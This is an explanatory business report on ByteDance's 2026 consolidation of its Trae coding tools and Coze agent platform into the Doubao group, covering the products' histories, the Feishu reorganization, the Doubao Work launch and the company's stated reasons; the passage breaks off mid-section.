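# ByteDance's merger of Trae and Coze into Doubao in August 2026

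## ByteDance's AI work products before August 2026

On August 24, 2026, reports emerged that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, was moving its Trae and Coze teams into the group that makes Doubao, its AI assistant and the most used AI app in China. Trae is an AI coding platform, and Coze is a platform for building AI agents and applications with little or no code. A day later, the Doubao group launched Doubao Work, a separate AI product for office tasks. eWeek's *ByteDance Doubao Work* credits Bloomberg with the news about the teams, and Yicai Global's *ByteDance Launches Doubao Work as China’s Tech Giants Pivot to Office AI* covers the launch.

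Trae began as a tool for programmers, and Coze as a tool for building chatbots. By mid-2026 both also did office work, and Doubao handled lighter office tasks.

### Agents, editors, command lines and canvases

An agent is an AI system that plans steps and uses tools to finish a task, while a plain chatbot only answers. Suppose a manager wants to know which suppliers raised their prices this year. A chatbot can explain how to find out. An agent with access to the company's files opens the invoices, pulls out the prices, compares them with last year's and writes up the result. If an invoice is missing, the agent can look for it elsewhere.

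Developers write, run and debug software in a code editor, or integrated development environment (IDE). AI editors also help with the code, from finishing a half-typed line to changing several files on request. Trae's editor offers two levels of help, according to the introduction to a course on it by freeCodeCamp, a site that teaches programming. In IDE mode, it works like a standard editor with code completion. In SOLO mode, the developer describes a goal in plain English, hands over whole stages of the work to the AI and supervises.

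Users control a command-line tool by typing instructions into a text window instead of clicking buttons or menus. If a user types "find out why the login test fails and fix it", for instance, the tool reads the files, edits them and prints what it did. Other programs can issue the same instructions, so a company can have the tool check the day's changes automatically every night.

A low-code workflow is a sequence of steps that a person arranges on a visual canvas, with a model handling some of them. A small shop might build one that takes in a customer's email, has a model sort it as a complaint, order or question, looks up the order number, and sends the matching reply. *Exploring the power of Coze's no-code platform*, a bachelor's thesis at Aalto University in Finland, describes low-code platforms as a response to demand from people with little programming background, who use visual tools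 and ready-made components instead of a programming language.

Workflows and agents can produce the same result and are easy to confuse. DoNews' *份额第一却被字节下线*, a November 2026 article on Coze's history, distinguishes them by who chooses the next step. In a workflow, a person sets the steps in advance and the model carries them out, while an agent chooses each step based on what it has found so far.

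### Trae: from a plugin to an office app

Trae's predecessor was MarsCode, a plugin ByteDance released in 2024 that adds AI suggestions to other companies' editors. ByteDance later made it part of the Trae brand. According to Trae's website, the plugin came first, followed by an editor and then SOLO.

The international version of Trae came out in January 2025 with two American models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A Chinese version followed on March 3. TechNode (2025) reported that it ran on ByteDance's own Doubao-1.5-Pro and let users switch to two models from the Chinese lab DeepSeek. ByteDance uses the name Doubao for both its models and its assistant. Although Trae's Chinese version ran on a Doubao model, Trae had nothing to do with the Doubao team's app until August 2026. Trae's changelog records upgrades to its "VSCode base version", which means that ByteDance built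 Trae on Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's free and widely used code editor.

The most ambitious feature in Trae's early versions was Builder mode. The user described an application in ordinary language, and the AI planned it, wrote the files and showed a live preview. Over the following months, the developers let users make their own agents, connect them to outside tools and allow them to run commands without asking each time, except for commands on the user's blocklist.

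Trae's command-line tools also date back to 2025. In June of that year, ByteDance published the source code of Trae Agent, which Amplifying's *Trae / Trae Agent* describes as a modular command-line and research agent for software engineering. Trae Agent is at least closely related to the tool ByteDance called Trae CLI by 2026. Its developers advertised that it ranked first on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether an AI can fix real bugs reported in open-source projects. They reached that score with Anthropic's Claude 4, so the model accounts for a good part of the result.

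SOLO mode, which arrived in July 2025, was the larger change. DoNews' *实测新版TRAE* (2026), a hands-on review from October 2026, gives the launch date as July 21, while TRAE (2026) dates its own announcement July 17. Until then the developer wrote code and the AI made suggestions alongside. With SOLO the developer handed over a task and came back to check it. Trae's changelog makes it possible to follow what happened in between. Someone who asked for a booking page for a hair salon would go through roughly these steps:

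1. The AI turned the request into a product requirements document, a written description of what the page should do, which the user could edit.
2. It wrote the code, moving between the editor, a browser and a terminal as the work required, with the matching panel opening on screen each time so that the user could watch.
3. It ran the page and picked up error messages from the browser.
4. The user could click on a single element, say the calendar, and ask for a change to that alone.
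5. One more click put the page online and produced a link to share.

In November 2025, version 3.0 opened SOLO to all users and gave it two built-in agents. According to TRAE, SOLO Coder was for complex programming projects and SOLO Builder was for quickly making an application from start to finish. SOLO Coder could draw up a plan before making changes and delegate parts of the work to other agents the user had set up. Users could also run several tasks at once.

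Trae had over one million monthly users in May 2025, according to KrASIA's *ByteDance's Trae reaches usage milestone* (2025). In late December, it had more than 6 million registered users worldwide and more than 1.6 million monthly users, according to Trae's own review of the year, cited by DoNews. A bit over a quarter of registered users were therefore active in a given month. About 6,000 people wrote code with Trae on more than 200 days of 2025. That is fewer than one in 250 monthly users, but 200 days is most of a working year, and Trae had only launched that January (March in China).

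These are good numbers for a programming tool, but Doubao, a consumer app, had more than 200 times as many monthly users by the spring of 2026.

The move toward office work followed fairly naturally from SOLO. DoNews argues that writing code is only one part of a whole development job, and uses an example from Trae's product materials, a sign-up website for an event. Someone has to set the registration rules, decide what each page should contain and what happens to submitted forms, write and test the code, and then write instructions for whoever will run the site. Half of these tasks are paperwork, and the tool already wrote requirements documents for programmers, so writing documents for everyone else was a small step.

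This argument explains why Trae's developers would add documents to a coding tool. It explains less well why they would build a separate app for people who don't code at all, which is what they did next. The dates are fairly clear:

- On March 31, 2026, Trae announced a new SOLO as a free test version with its own desktop and web apps, open only to people with an invitation code. A mobile app followed on May 6.
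- On May 28 somebody applied to register "TRAE Work" as a trade mark in Britain. The entry in the UK Intellectual Property Office's *Trade Mark Journal No.2026/024* (2026) covers software for "generating reports, presentations, written content, and software applications".
- On June 9 Trae introduced Trae Work itself, with the line "Let TRAE Work for You". A design mode came on June 25.

Trae Work most likely grew out of the SOLO apps. It had the same three versions (desktop, web and mobile) and came out only five weeks after the last SOLO app. The trade mark entry is decent evidence of what ByteDance intended, but it doesn't reliably show what the software could do, because applicants tend to list everything they might later want to sell.

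Trae's launch page carried the slogan "More than coding" and listed six sample tasks. Three were research tasks: reading research papers and writing a literature review, researching a short-video platform and making a presentation, and gathering data on the AI market and analyzing the trends. The other three were software tasks: building a language-learning platform, writing a guide to a code repository, and making a pixel-art game about giant robots. The app had a Work mode and a Code mode to match these two kinds of task.

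Trae Work was never purely an office app, since it could write software, as Trae's editor could. Trae's developers seem to have dealt with this overlap by renaming the editor. Releasebot's *TRAE Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which copies software makers' update notices, has notes for "TraeCode" from July 18, 2026, and for "TraeWork", now written as one word, from July 21. The name TraeCode may be a little older than those notes. From then on, Trae's update notes had separate entries for the two products. TraeCode got a browser settings page and bug fixes, while TraeWork got templates, a marketplace and video generation, which programmers don't particularly need.

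In August, ByteDance had an editor, a command-line tool and an office app under one brand. The office app was eleven weeks old when ByteDance moved the team, and it stopped being a standalone app in October.

### Coze: from chatbots to office work

Coze began as an answer to GPTs, the custom versions of ChatGPT that OpenAI let people make from November 2023. In December 2023, *ByteDance Reported to Launch AI Chatbot-Building Platform in December* (Li, 2023) cited a South China Morning Post report on an internal ByteDance memo about a "bot development platform", with a public test version due by the end of the month. Coze opened overseas that month.

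The Chinese version followed on February 1, 2024. In *TikTok owner ByteDance launches its answer to OpenAI’s GPTs*, Feng describes a platform that let users create bots without coding. Users could share their bots on Feishu, ByteDance's workplace software, and on WeChat, which belongs to its rival Tencent. OpenAI does not offer its services in China. Days before the launch, ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo, had criticized employees as "too slow to react" to ChatGPT (TechNode, 2024).

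TestingCatalog's *ICYMI*, an early look at Coze, lists plugins that connected a bot to outside services, a knowledge base for the user's own material, and scheduled tasks, such as a daily news summary. DoNews uses the same example to explain what the canvas was for. In late 2023, a model could write a decent summary of an article it was given, but it could not reliably find the day's news, remove the duplicates, sort what was left and write it up from a single request. Someone who wanted that had to collect the articles by hand every morning or ask a programmer to connect the steps.

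On Coze's canvas, a person who knew the subject could connect them instead. Take an analyst who wants a briefing on the battery industry to reach her colleagues each morning:

1. She sets a schedule, so that the workflow starts by itself every day at, say, seven.
2. She adds a search step and tells it which sources to cover and how far back to look.
3. She adds a filter that drops anything older than 24 hours and removes repeated reports of the same event. Both rules are exact, so ordinary program code can apply them without a model.
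4. She passes the remaining articles to a model, with instructions to group them by topic and pull out the main points. She can specify that each summary must keep company names and figures.
5. She runs the whole thing once and reads the result.
6. She publishes it to a channel that Coze supports, such as Feishu, or connects it to one of her company's own systems through an interface for other programs.

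The canvas was most useful in step 5. If the briefing leaves out a widely reported factory fire, the analyst can open the output of each step in turn to find out why. The search may not have covered the newspaper that broke the story, the filter may have removed the article as a duplicate, or the model may have received the article but left it out of the summary. Each problem has a different fix, and she can find the right one without reading any code. If she had used a single long request to a model, she would have only the finished text to examine.

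The drawback is that she has to think of everything beforehand. A workflow set up to search five sources will miss important news that appears only in a sixth.

Coze had about 4.58 million monthly users in June 2025, according to a count by the research firm Feifan that DoNews cites second-hand. That is nearly three times Trae's figure for the end of 2025, but the comparison is rough because the two figures come from different firms and Coze's counts visitors. DoNews also reports that Coze had the largest share of China's public-cloud market for agent-building platforms in 2025, at 19.3%. In July 2025 ByteDance released the source code of Coze's development platform and of a companion tool for running and monitoring agents, so companies with their own engineers could install Coze on their own machines.

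By then the Coze team had already started on a different product, which became known as Coze Space. KrASIA's *ByteDance launches Coze, its new AI agent platform, in beta*, an English version of an article by the Chinese business outlet LatePost, covers the product's first test on April 18, 2025. (It also puts Coze's original launch in mid-2023, which is hard to reconcile with the December memo.) By early 2024, people had made thousands of chatbot-style apps on Coze, for uses ranging from looking up facts to emotional support. Most struggled to attract users and struggled even more to keep them. Apps that did one specific job at work did better at both, so the team concluded that it should concentrate on those.

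Coze Space no longer required users to draw anything. They stated a task, and a general-purpose agent carried it out in one of two modes. In exploration mode the agent started immediately, while in planning mode it wrote out its steps, waited for approval and kept asking questions as it worked. LatePost's testers found planning mode more effective for complicated assignments. A member of the Coze team compared the agent to "an inexperienced intern", and LatePost's tests supported the comparison. When asked for the American tariffs on five kinds of goods, including T-shirts and antibiotics, the agent got two right and gave outdated figures for the other three. A more specialized agent, which ByteDance had developed with the brokerage Huatai Securities, spent about 40 minutes analyzing how tariffs would affect the battery maker CATL and produced a thorough report that included a few invented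 details.

Those results date from April 2025, and models have improved a lot since, so they are better evidence of what the team was aiming at than of how well Coze worked in 2026. The team was clearly aiming at office work. Users could upload a table of data as a CSV file (a plain-text format that any spreadsheet program can save), and Coze would turn it into a database and answer questions about it. The team had also turned Feishu's documents and spreadsheets into tools that an agent could call. With the user's permission, an agent could read a Feishu spreadsheet and write its results back into Feishu without any uploading. By 2026, *Coze (ByteDance)*, an entry in the consultancy Onepoint's guide to agent products, described Coze as "Workplace AI" as well as a development platform.

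Coze therefore had two rather different products under one name by the time of the merger. One was the canvas, where people built tools that ran the same way every time, and the other was an assistant that took requests. The assistant competed with the canvas to some extent, since a person who can ask for a battery briefing has less reason to build a tool that writes one. It also competed with Trae Work and Doubao.

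### Doubao, Feishu and Volcano Engine

Doubao was the largest of these products, with 382.3 million monthly users in June 2026, against 167.2 million for Alibaba's Qwen in second place and 130 million for DeepSeek, according to figures from the research firm QuestMobile published by Caixin Global (2026). Most people used it for everyday tasks: asking questions, looking things up, drafting a few paragraphs, or making pictures, videos and songs. As of May 2026, its work functions were mainly generating slide presentations and building small applications. Huxiu's *豆包收费，别掉进Grok的坑里* (2026), a commentary on Doubao's plans to charge for some features, calls them shallow, "light office" tools.

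Huxiu attributes the shallowness to ByteDance's decision to put AI coding, whose importance it had seen early, into Trae and Coze rather than Doubao. Programmers liked both products, but the decision left Doubao, which had hundreds of millions of users, without the abilities people were most willing to pay for. Trae and Coze had those abilities but only a few million users at most.

Feishu, sold abroad as Lark, is ByteDance's workplace software for chat, documents and meetings. It matters here because companies keep in it the information an AI agent needs for office work. To prepare a weekly report, for example, an agent needs documents, tables and chat messages about changed deadlines. Feishu's customers have all of these in one place, along with the rules about who may see what. Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business, sells access to ByteDance's models and other software to companies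 and developers. Until the end of July 2026, Feishu had its own product and sales teams. Caixin Global (2026) reported that ByteDance was about to divide them between Doubao and Volcano Engine.

Trae and Coze both belonged to a department called Product R&D and Engineering Architecture, outside the Doubao group. A lack of communication between rival departments may well explain why Doubao's office assistant overlapped with theirs. It can't explain the overlap between Trae Work and Coze's assistant, since both came out of the same department and Trae Work appeared more than a year after Coze had turned to office tasks. Either ByteDance was content to have both, in the manner of the internal competition that Chinese business calls "horse racing", or each team followed its own users and arrived at a similar product. The second explanation fits the histories of the two products well, though both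 could be true.

### One spreadsheet, several products

ByteDance's AI work products had come to overlap on tasks such as analyzing a sales manager's spreadsheet of quarterly figures by region and making slides from the results.

By June 2026, a manager could give Trae Work a data file and ask it to analyze the trends and generate a presentation. Its launch page included both among its sample tasks, and DoNews, looking back in October, describes it as the Trae app for documents, spreadsheets and slides.

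Doubao could certainly make slides by May 2026. The evidence that it could handle spreadsheets is a little thinner. Huxiu, citing the outlet Yicai, quotes a person familiar with the plans as saying that the paid version would focus on uses including presentations and data analysis. Doubao would probably have been enough for one quarter's figures in a small table, but Huxiu thought it too light for the kind of work a large or messy file involves.

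Coze, by contrast, had been able to take in a data file and answer questions about it since April 2025, and it could fetch the spreadsheet from Feishu by itself if the manager kept it there. In LatePost's tests, it usually produced an interactive web page with the main findings and a longer, more detailed report. She could present from the web page, though her boss might expect slides. If the same meeting took place every quarter, she could also lay out the steps once on Coze's canvas and get the figures in the same form each time, an option the other two products didn't advertise.

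Even the Trae editor could have done it by writing a small program to draw the charts, but no sales manager would work that way. The parts that overlapped least with ByteDance's other products were the editor and command-line tool in Trae and the canvas in Coze.

The office products still differed mostly in depth and in where the manager's files were, and the difference in file location was also shrinking. Coze's link to Feishu had once set it apart. On August 18, 2026, six days before the reports of the merger, an update to Trae's mobile app listed all of a user's Feishu documents on its home page and let the user add them to a task with one button.

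## What ByteDance changed between July 30 and August 25, 2026

ByteDance had already begun to reorganize the teams behind Feishu and Trae when the Feishu button reached Trae's users. It split Feishu in two on July 30. By the time Doubao Work launched less than four weeks later, Zhao Qi, the head of Doubao's product team, had gone from running one product to running most of ByteDance's AI tools for work.

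### July 30: splitting Feishu

In an internal email, ByteDance divided Feishu's staff by function. The staff who design and build the software joined Doubao's product team in a new group under Zhao. The marketing, sales and customer service staff joined Volcano Engine in a new unit, the Creativity Service Platform, under Volcano Engine's head, Tan Dai. According to Dong Yuqing's *字节两大产品团队整合* (2026), which drew on a person close to ByteDance, Xie Xin, who ran Feishu, would report to Zhao. Feishu's head of sales, Lin Chan, and its head of strategy and marketing, Shi Zhijun, would report to Tan.

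Suppose a logistics firm uses Feishu and wants a better spreadsheet. Until July, the staff who sold it the software and those who could improve the spreadsheet worked for the same boss. Afterwards, the firm's account manager worked for Tan and had to take the request to Zhao's side of the company, but also had more to sell. According to TechNode's *ByteDance restructures AI business, merging Doubao and Feishu product teams* (2026), the new unit handles both "model-as-a-service", where customers pay to use a ByteDance model from their own programs, and "software-as-a-service", where they subscribe to a finished application such as Feishu.

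This was a large demotion for Feishu. According to Caixin, it had been one of six business units whose heads reported directly to the chief executive, Liang Rubo. Chaoyong AI's *终于，张一鸣迎来了「豆包办公」时刻* (2026), a commentary from the following day, describes the new chain of command, in which Xie reports to Zhao, Zhao to Zhu Jun, who is in charge of AI, and Zhu to Liang. Xie had spent ten of 12 years at ByteDance building Feishu. Zhao had run Doubao's product only since September 2025, after jobs in advertising, user growth and human resources.

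ByteDance said that Feishu's existing products and services would not change. Caixin's *Tech Brief (July 31)* (2026) also reports this promise.

The two product teams had been working together on at least one product before they merged. A Doubao Enterprise Edition, which Feishu's team had done much to develop, was already in testing with some Feishu customers on the day of the email. Wallstreetcn's *字节重大调整，豆包和火山吃下了飞书* (2026) describes it as a general AI work tool with Feishu's documents, spreadsheets, meetings and group chats built in, so customers did not have to connect them. It could also answer questions from a company's own stored knowledge and had controls over who could see what.

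On August 6, a week after the split, Liang told employees at ByteDance's midyear staff meeting that he hoped Doubao would become a "backbone" business.

### August 24: moving Trae and Coze

The Trae and Coze teams followed Feishu's 25 days later. Zhang Yuxin's *字节AI 生产力整合* (2026), an exclusive for Intelligent Emergence, the AI publication of the Chinese business outlet 36Kr, reported that both entire teams would join Doubao. Their product and operations staff would report to Zhao.

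| Date | Team | Previous place | New boss |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 30 | Feishu product, under Xie Xin | Feishu, with Xie reporting to Liang Rubo | Zhao Qi, Doubao |
| July 30 | Feishu marketing, sales and customer service | Feishu | Tan Dai, Volcano Engine |
| August 24 | Trae product and operations | Product R&D and Engineering Architecture | Zhao Qi, Doubao |
| August 24 | Coze product and operations | Product R&D and Engineering Architecture | Zhao Qi, Doubao |

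36Kr gave a reporting line for "product and operations" but none for the programmers who wrote Trae and Coze. If the teams moved as a whole, the programmers presumably moved too, but they could report to a technical manager other than Zhao. The timing is also slightly unclear, because 36Kr described the integration as complete and, in the same sentence, wrote that the teams "will" join Doubao. Most likely ByteDance had made the decision and told the managers, and the move was still going on.

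The news about the products had three parts, and they should be kept apart because they promised quite different things:

- **Trae Work and Coze** were to be combined with Doubao's features for office work.
- **Trae IDE and Trae CLI**, the code editor and the command-line tool, were to continue as a line of coding products under the Doubao brand.
- **Existing users** of any of these products were to keep their rights.

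This was fairly reassuring for a programmer who used the Trae editor, because the product would continue under a new parent brand and new management. A sales manager who made slides in Trae Work learned much less, because "combined" could mean several things. Under the plan as 36Kr reported it, ByteDance could copy Trae Work's best features into Doubao and leave the app running, close the app and move its users, or keep both apps and have one team build the parts they shared.

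Coze's users had the least information about what would happen to their product. The plan separated Trae's programming tools from its office app, but in 36Kr's account all of Coze would be merged together, with no separate plan for its canvas. An analyst who used Coze to run a battery briefing every morning could not tell from the news whether the briefing would still run in a year.

Shi Can (2026), in *赛马之后，字节收兵*, described the plan a bit more loosely, writing that the "relevant capabilities" of Trae Work and Coze would be combined with Doubao's. Under that wording, the rest of Coze could stay where it was. But Shi was summarizing 36Kr's report, so the phrase is weak evidence of what ByteDance intended.

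Coze had also changed since its assistant was tested in 2025. Caijing magazine's *字节跳动发布“豆包工作”，大厂AI办公竞争加剧* (2026) describes Coze 3.0, released in 2026, as a platform where teams work together with AI. That may be why ByteDance grouped Coze with the office products.

### ByteDance's statement

ByteDance answered questions about the news with a single sentence in Chinese, saying that the adjustment was intended to "better coordinate product and technical resources" and to "provide users with a higher-quality AI work experience", and that "existing users' rights and interests will not be affected". ByteDance didn't name Trae, Coze, Zhao or Doubao Work, but it referred to "this adjustment" and disputed nothing in 36Kr's report. It is therefore reasonable to take the reply as confirmation of the reorganization, though it doesn't confirm every detail of the product plan.

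How much ByteDance promised depends on the meaning of *quanyi* (权益), translated here as "rights and interests". Chinese app companies often use the word for what a subscriber is entitled to. A day later, coverage of the Doubao Work launch used it for the 30 days of subscription benefits that new users could claim. On a narrow reading, ByteDance promised that people would get what they had paid for, which it could do even after closing a product, for example by refunding the unused months or moving them to another product. On a broad reading, it promised that people could go on using the products much as before, including whatever they had built with them.

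The English version leans toward the broad reading. Caixin's *ByteDance Consolidates AI Office Tools Around Doubao* (2026) says the company aims to coordinate its resources "while preserving existing users' rights and services". "Services" has no counterpart in the Chinese sentence. Caixin may have received a different text, or someone may have translated *quanyi* broadly. The added word matters because a refund preserves a subscriber's rights but not the service.

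In July, ByteDance explicitly promised Feishu's customers that existing products and services would remain unchanged. It made no such promise to Trae's and Coze's users, only the one about their rights. I would not conclude much from this difference alone, since a company has more time to choose its words for a planned announcement than for a reply to a journalist.

### August 25: launching Doubao Work

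36Kr had also reported that Doubao would launch a separate office product within the week, and Doubao Work launched the next morning. According to Beijing Business Today's *“豆包工作”上场* (2026), ByteDance and Feishu posted the same message from their official WeChat accounts, introducing Doubao Work as "a new partner", while Doubao Work's own account published its first post.

On its first day, Doubao Work was available as a desktop program from its website, inside the latest desktop version of Doubao, and inside Feishu. Long notes in *字节加入企业办公Agent大战* that the Feishu entrance was the Doubao Enterprise Edition entrance, renamed. A company that had been testing the Enterprise Edition in July therefore found Doubao Work in the same place in August.

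Before the launch, ByteDance had already renamed Feishu's assistant, Aily, "Doubao Work Partner". In the week before August 24, Doubao's developers added remote control of a computer, a virtual Windows desktop, a cloud computer and more than 200 skills and connectors, which let the agent do specific jobs or use other software. They also added a "Work" button at the top of the desktop version that switched it to an agent mode for complicated tasks.

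The first version of Doubao Work can't have resulted from the Trae and Coze teams' move on August 24, because a product like this takes more than a day to build. People from those teams may have helped earlier, but the visible groundwork was in Doubao and Feishu. 36Kr wrote that Doubao would later reuse Trae's and Coze's experience. Anything the merger added would therefore show up in versions released after the launch.

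ByteDance's teams for work agents were now in the Doubao group, which also runs the consumer assistant. Doubao Work was one product in Zhao's group, and the plan gave the Trae editor and command-line tool a separate line. Beijing Business Today therefore went slightly too far in concluding that ByteDance had gathered all these teams under Doubao Work, though 36Kr expected Doubao Work to become ByteDance's single brand for office AI.

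### Where the news came from

Stanciuc (2026), in *ByteDance tops China's AI revenue at $4bn, folds Lark into Doubao*, credits the July news to the South China Morning Post, which had seen an internal memo. ByteDance confirmed the main points the same day. The August 24 news came from a media report and a short reply from the company.

The report spread quickly. At 4:08 p.m., the Chinese portal Sina had a copy of 36Kr's article, which already included ByteDance's reply. A minute later, Wallstreetcn's *TRAE、扣子并入豆包* (2026) had the news in nearly the same words. ifeng Tech's *字节跳动整合AI办公产品* (2026) followed at 4:19 and credited Intelligent Emergence. By that evening, plenty of articles about the story were online, and they agreed because they had the same source.

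Bloomberg, which eWeek credits with the news, is the best candidate for a second source. Jing Daily's *ByteDance folds AI tools Into Doubao super-app to fight Tencent*, a short notice from just before the launch, attributes the plan to "people familiar with the private plans". The notice doesn't name Bloomberg, but it is probably a shortened version of Bloomberg's story, because it gives the same figure for Tencent's rival product WorkBuddy, 21 million visits in June, that eWeek takes from Bloomberg. If so, Bloomberg had its own sources, and two newsrooms learned of the move independently.

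Yicai Global wrote on August 25 that it had "also learned" of the move. It may have had a source inside ByteDance, or its reporter may have read 36Kr. Its wording is close to 36Kr's, so it adds little independent confirmation.

The evidence is uneven as a result:

- For the transfer of the two teams, there are 36Kr's report, Bloomberg's report and a reply in which ByteDance spoke of the adjustment as a fact. This is about as solid as company news gets without a published memo.
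- For Zhao's role and the separate plans for each product, nearly everything leads back to 36Kr. eWeek repeats the product plan but does not attribute it to Bloomberg.
- For the promise to existing users, the source is ByteDance itself, in its Chinese reply and its statement to Caixin.

36Kr's account deserves a good deal of trust even where it is the only source. Its sources correctly gave Doubao Work's name, purpose and launch week, so they were probably close to the teams involved. But a launch the next day is much easier to predict than what ByteDance will do with its older products over the following months, which its managers may not have decided yet.

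### What ByteDance did not disclose

ByteDance gave no headcount for either reorganization, so it is hard to judge how much Doubao gained. A few dozen people from Trae and Coze would have been a modest addition to Zhao's group, while several hundred could have changed what it was able to build. The company also said nothing about job cuts, or about whether the teams brought their budgets with them. It did publish a favorable figure on July 30, when it announced that its language-model business was earning at a rate of $4 billion a year, according to Caixin.

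Neither 36Kr's report nor ByteDance's reply covered whether Zhao would give Trae and Coze more or less computing power than their old department had given them. Agents use a lot of computing power because a single task can involve many calls to a model, and the two products now shared a boss with an assistant that had hundreds of millions of users. Users would notice a change fairly directly, in waiting times and usage limits.

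ByteDance also gave no timetable for combining the products and did not say who would run Trae and Coze from day to day. A Coze customer deciding in late August whether to build another workflow had no date to plan around. Doubao Work's new users had 30 free days, but eWeek noted that ByteDance had not said what it would charge afterwards.

Perhaps the largest omission was what would happen to the overseas versions. Trae and Coze both had users outside China, but Doubao is a Chinese brand, and ByteDance's assistant for other countries is called Dola. A "coding product line under the Doubao brand" makes sense in China, but it left unclear whether the overseas editor would stay Trae, become part of Dola, or keep its old name with a team that mainly worked on products for China.

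## ByteDance's explanation: one main AI business

In its one-sentence reply on August 24, ByteDance said little about why it was moving Trae and Coze. At the August 6 staff meeting, its chief executive, Liang Rubo, had given fuller reasons for combining AI teams, and he added to them on September 15 at Feishu's annual conference. Both times he was explaining the July reorganization of Doubao, Feishu and Volcano Engine, and the main press reports don't quote him on Trae or Coze. It is a fairly safe inference that his reasons also apply to those two products, since ByteDance moved them only 25 days after Feishu and put them under the same manager.

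### The backbone principle

At the August meeting, an employee asked Liang what he had meant by "shrinking business width", a phrase he had used at a Volcano Engine conference. According to Times Finance, he said ByteDance had been concentrating its resources on its priorities for several years and had shed some businesses outside its core. Huxiu reported that he also said he didn't mean cutting businesses, only gathering resources in the few that could carry others.

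Liang then gave three principles for choosing what ByteDance works on. "Height first" means doing things that create additional value for society and that ByteDance can do better than other companies. "Thick backbone" means concentrating on a few especially important, closely related businesses. "Optimize for the long term" means not changing the plan because of short-term swings. In AI, that meant continuing to believe in artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) and to develop ByteDance's own models.

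He named three core businesses: AI, information platforms and transaction services. He said all three exchange computing for intelligence, a description loose enough to fit most large internet companies. More usefully, he added that a "backbone" business has to help other businesses as well as be large and important itself. His example was Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, which helps ByteDance's e-commerce and local services.

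On Douyin, someone can watch a video about a hotpot restaurant and buy a voucher for it in the same app. The voucher business didn't have to find that customer or have its own app, accounts or payment system. Doubao could do something similar for work products. Someone who asks Doubao to summarize a report is a likely customer for a tool that writes the whole report, and Doubao had far more such users than Trae or Coze did. By this argument, there was little reason to keep Trae and Coze separate from Doubao.

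The comparison with Douyin is weaker for large companies, because employees usually can't choose their work software the way a Douyin user can decide to buy a restaurant voucher. The people who choose it will ask about permissions, security and what happens when the agent makes a mistake. After the August meeting, the Chinese business magazine Caijing Tianxia argued that business customers want a tool that gets the work done without errors, not a pleasant chat companion, and that ByteDance would have to judge itself by contract renewals and revenue per user instead of daily users. Doubao's popularity should therefore help most with individual subscribers and small firms, while Feishu was the more valuable asset with larger customers.

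Liang said only that ByteDance hoped Doubao would become a backbone business. But Sina Finance's short news flash, *字节跳动整合豆包、飞书与火山引擎，AI业务重点转向ToB生产* (2026), stated that it would become one, and Caijing Tianxia described Douyin and Doubao as two backbones of equal rank. In August, only Douyin had shown that it could fill that role.

The principle was not entirely new. South China Morning Post's *ByteDance CEO wants to whip employees into shape* lists "focus on a few key businesses" among Liang's priorities in early 2024, long before Chinese companies were competing over office agents. This makes it less likely that he invented the principle afterwards to justify the merger. It also means the principle is very general. It could have justified putting Coze under Volcano Engine, or all the office products under Feishu, about as easily as merging Trae and Coze into Doubao.

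### Why agents made a difference

In a September speech, Liang gave a more specific reason that better explains the timing. *字节跳动CEO梁汝波：豆包、飞书与火山引擎整合后 将加大企业市场投入* (Wu Li, 2026) has the fullest account of the speech. Liang said that agents became usable at the end of 2025 and that companies then began adopting AI for work noticeably faster. An agent has to work with people, other agents and the software around it, and its abilities depend heavily on its model. So once agents are usable, "agents, AI models and collaborative work environments must be closely integrated" (Yicai Global, *China’s ByteDance to Invest More in Enterprise Market as AI Agents Mature*, 2026).

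If an employee asks an agent to arrange a meeting with everyone who commented on a budget document, the agent has to open the document, identify the commenters, check their calendars, book a room and send the invitations. The model has to plan those steps and choose the right function for each. The office software has to provide the functions in a form an agent can use, return error messages the model can interpret, and block access to any calendar the employee isn't allowed to see. If the booking fails, the cause may lie in the model, the agent or the calendar software. A team that controls all three can make the fix wherever it is easiest, without three separate departments first having to agree on who is responsible.

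Feishu reported that the number of its functions agents could use grew from 247 in March 2026 to 767 in September. According to Huashang Taolue, a Chinese business publication, the success rate rose from 78% to 95% over the same period. This increase matters more than it may seem to because agents usually take many actions in a row. If the rate applies to each action, and a single failure ruins the task, a ten-step task would succeed about 8% of the time at the old rate and about 60% at the new one. Both figures are probably too low because real agents can often retry a failed step, but improving the office software can still make an agent much more useful without any change to the model.

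But most of that improvement probably came before the merger could have had much effect. Feishu was a separate business until July 30, and much of the work must have been under way by then. Trae and Coze had both built links to Feishu's documents before they joined Doubao, so ByteDance's teams could evidently connect their products without a common boss. Liang's argument is still reasonable if he meant that a common boss speeds up the work and settles disputes about priorities, but that claim is weaker than his word "must" implies.

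The speech also described each product's role. Doubao Work supplies the intelligence, and Feishu holds a company's documents, tools and other context. Companies that want to build their own agents can get models, computing power and development tools from Volcano Engine, then connect the agents to Feishu. Feishu's role is clear enough, but Coze's is less clear, because helping companies build their own agents was a large part of what Coze did, and ByteDance had just put Coze's team in the Doubao group.

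Tying the products closely to ByteDance's own models also has a drawback. At the August meeting, Liang said that Doubao remained competitive as a consumer app and that Seedance, ByteDance's video model, was among the best in the world. But he said that ByteDance's language models had fallen further behind the leading foreign ones, according to Caixin's *ByteDance Accepts AI Gap, Sticks With In-House Models* (2026). He was prepared to accept this for a while. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, had told its researchers not to use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Yicai reported that Zhang would hold to this even if ByteDance temporarily trailed Chinese rivals such as DeepSeek and Qwen.

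Office agents rely on language models much more than on video models. An agent that depends closely on a weaker model will be weaker too, at least until the model catches up. Trae's international version had avoided this problem by using American models from the start. ByteDance could also offer outside models in closely integrated work products, but the more its developers fit the agent to one model, the less they gain from offering others. Liang's long-term principle therefore conflicted somewhat with his wish for strong work products in 2026.

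### The figures from Feishu

In August, Liang said that AI for work was developing "faster than expected" and that business customers had become more important. His main evidence was that more than nine in ten new Feishu customers also buy its AI products. Caijing Tianxia gives that figure for the second quarter of 2026, while ifeng Tech, reporting from the September conference, gives it for the first half of the year. In either case, these customers signed up while Feishu was still separate from Doubao.

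It is decent evidence that companies choosing office software in 2026 wanted AI with it. It also supports combining the sales teams, since a salesperson already selling Feishu can sell AI to the same customer. Writing about the July reorganization, Huxiu says Feishu and Volcano Engine had been approaching many of the same companies with separate marketing, sales and delivery teams. This raised ByteDance's costs and gave customers two sets of people to deal with.

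Several missing details make the figure hard to interpret:

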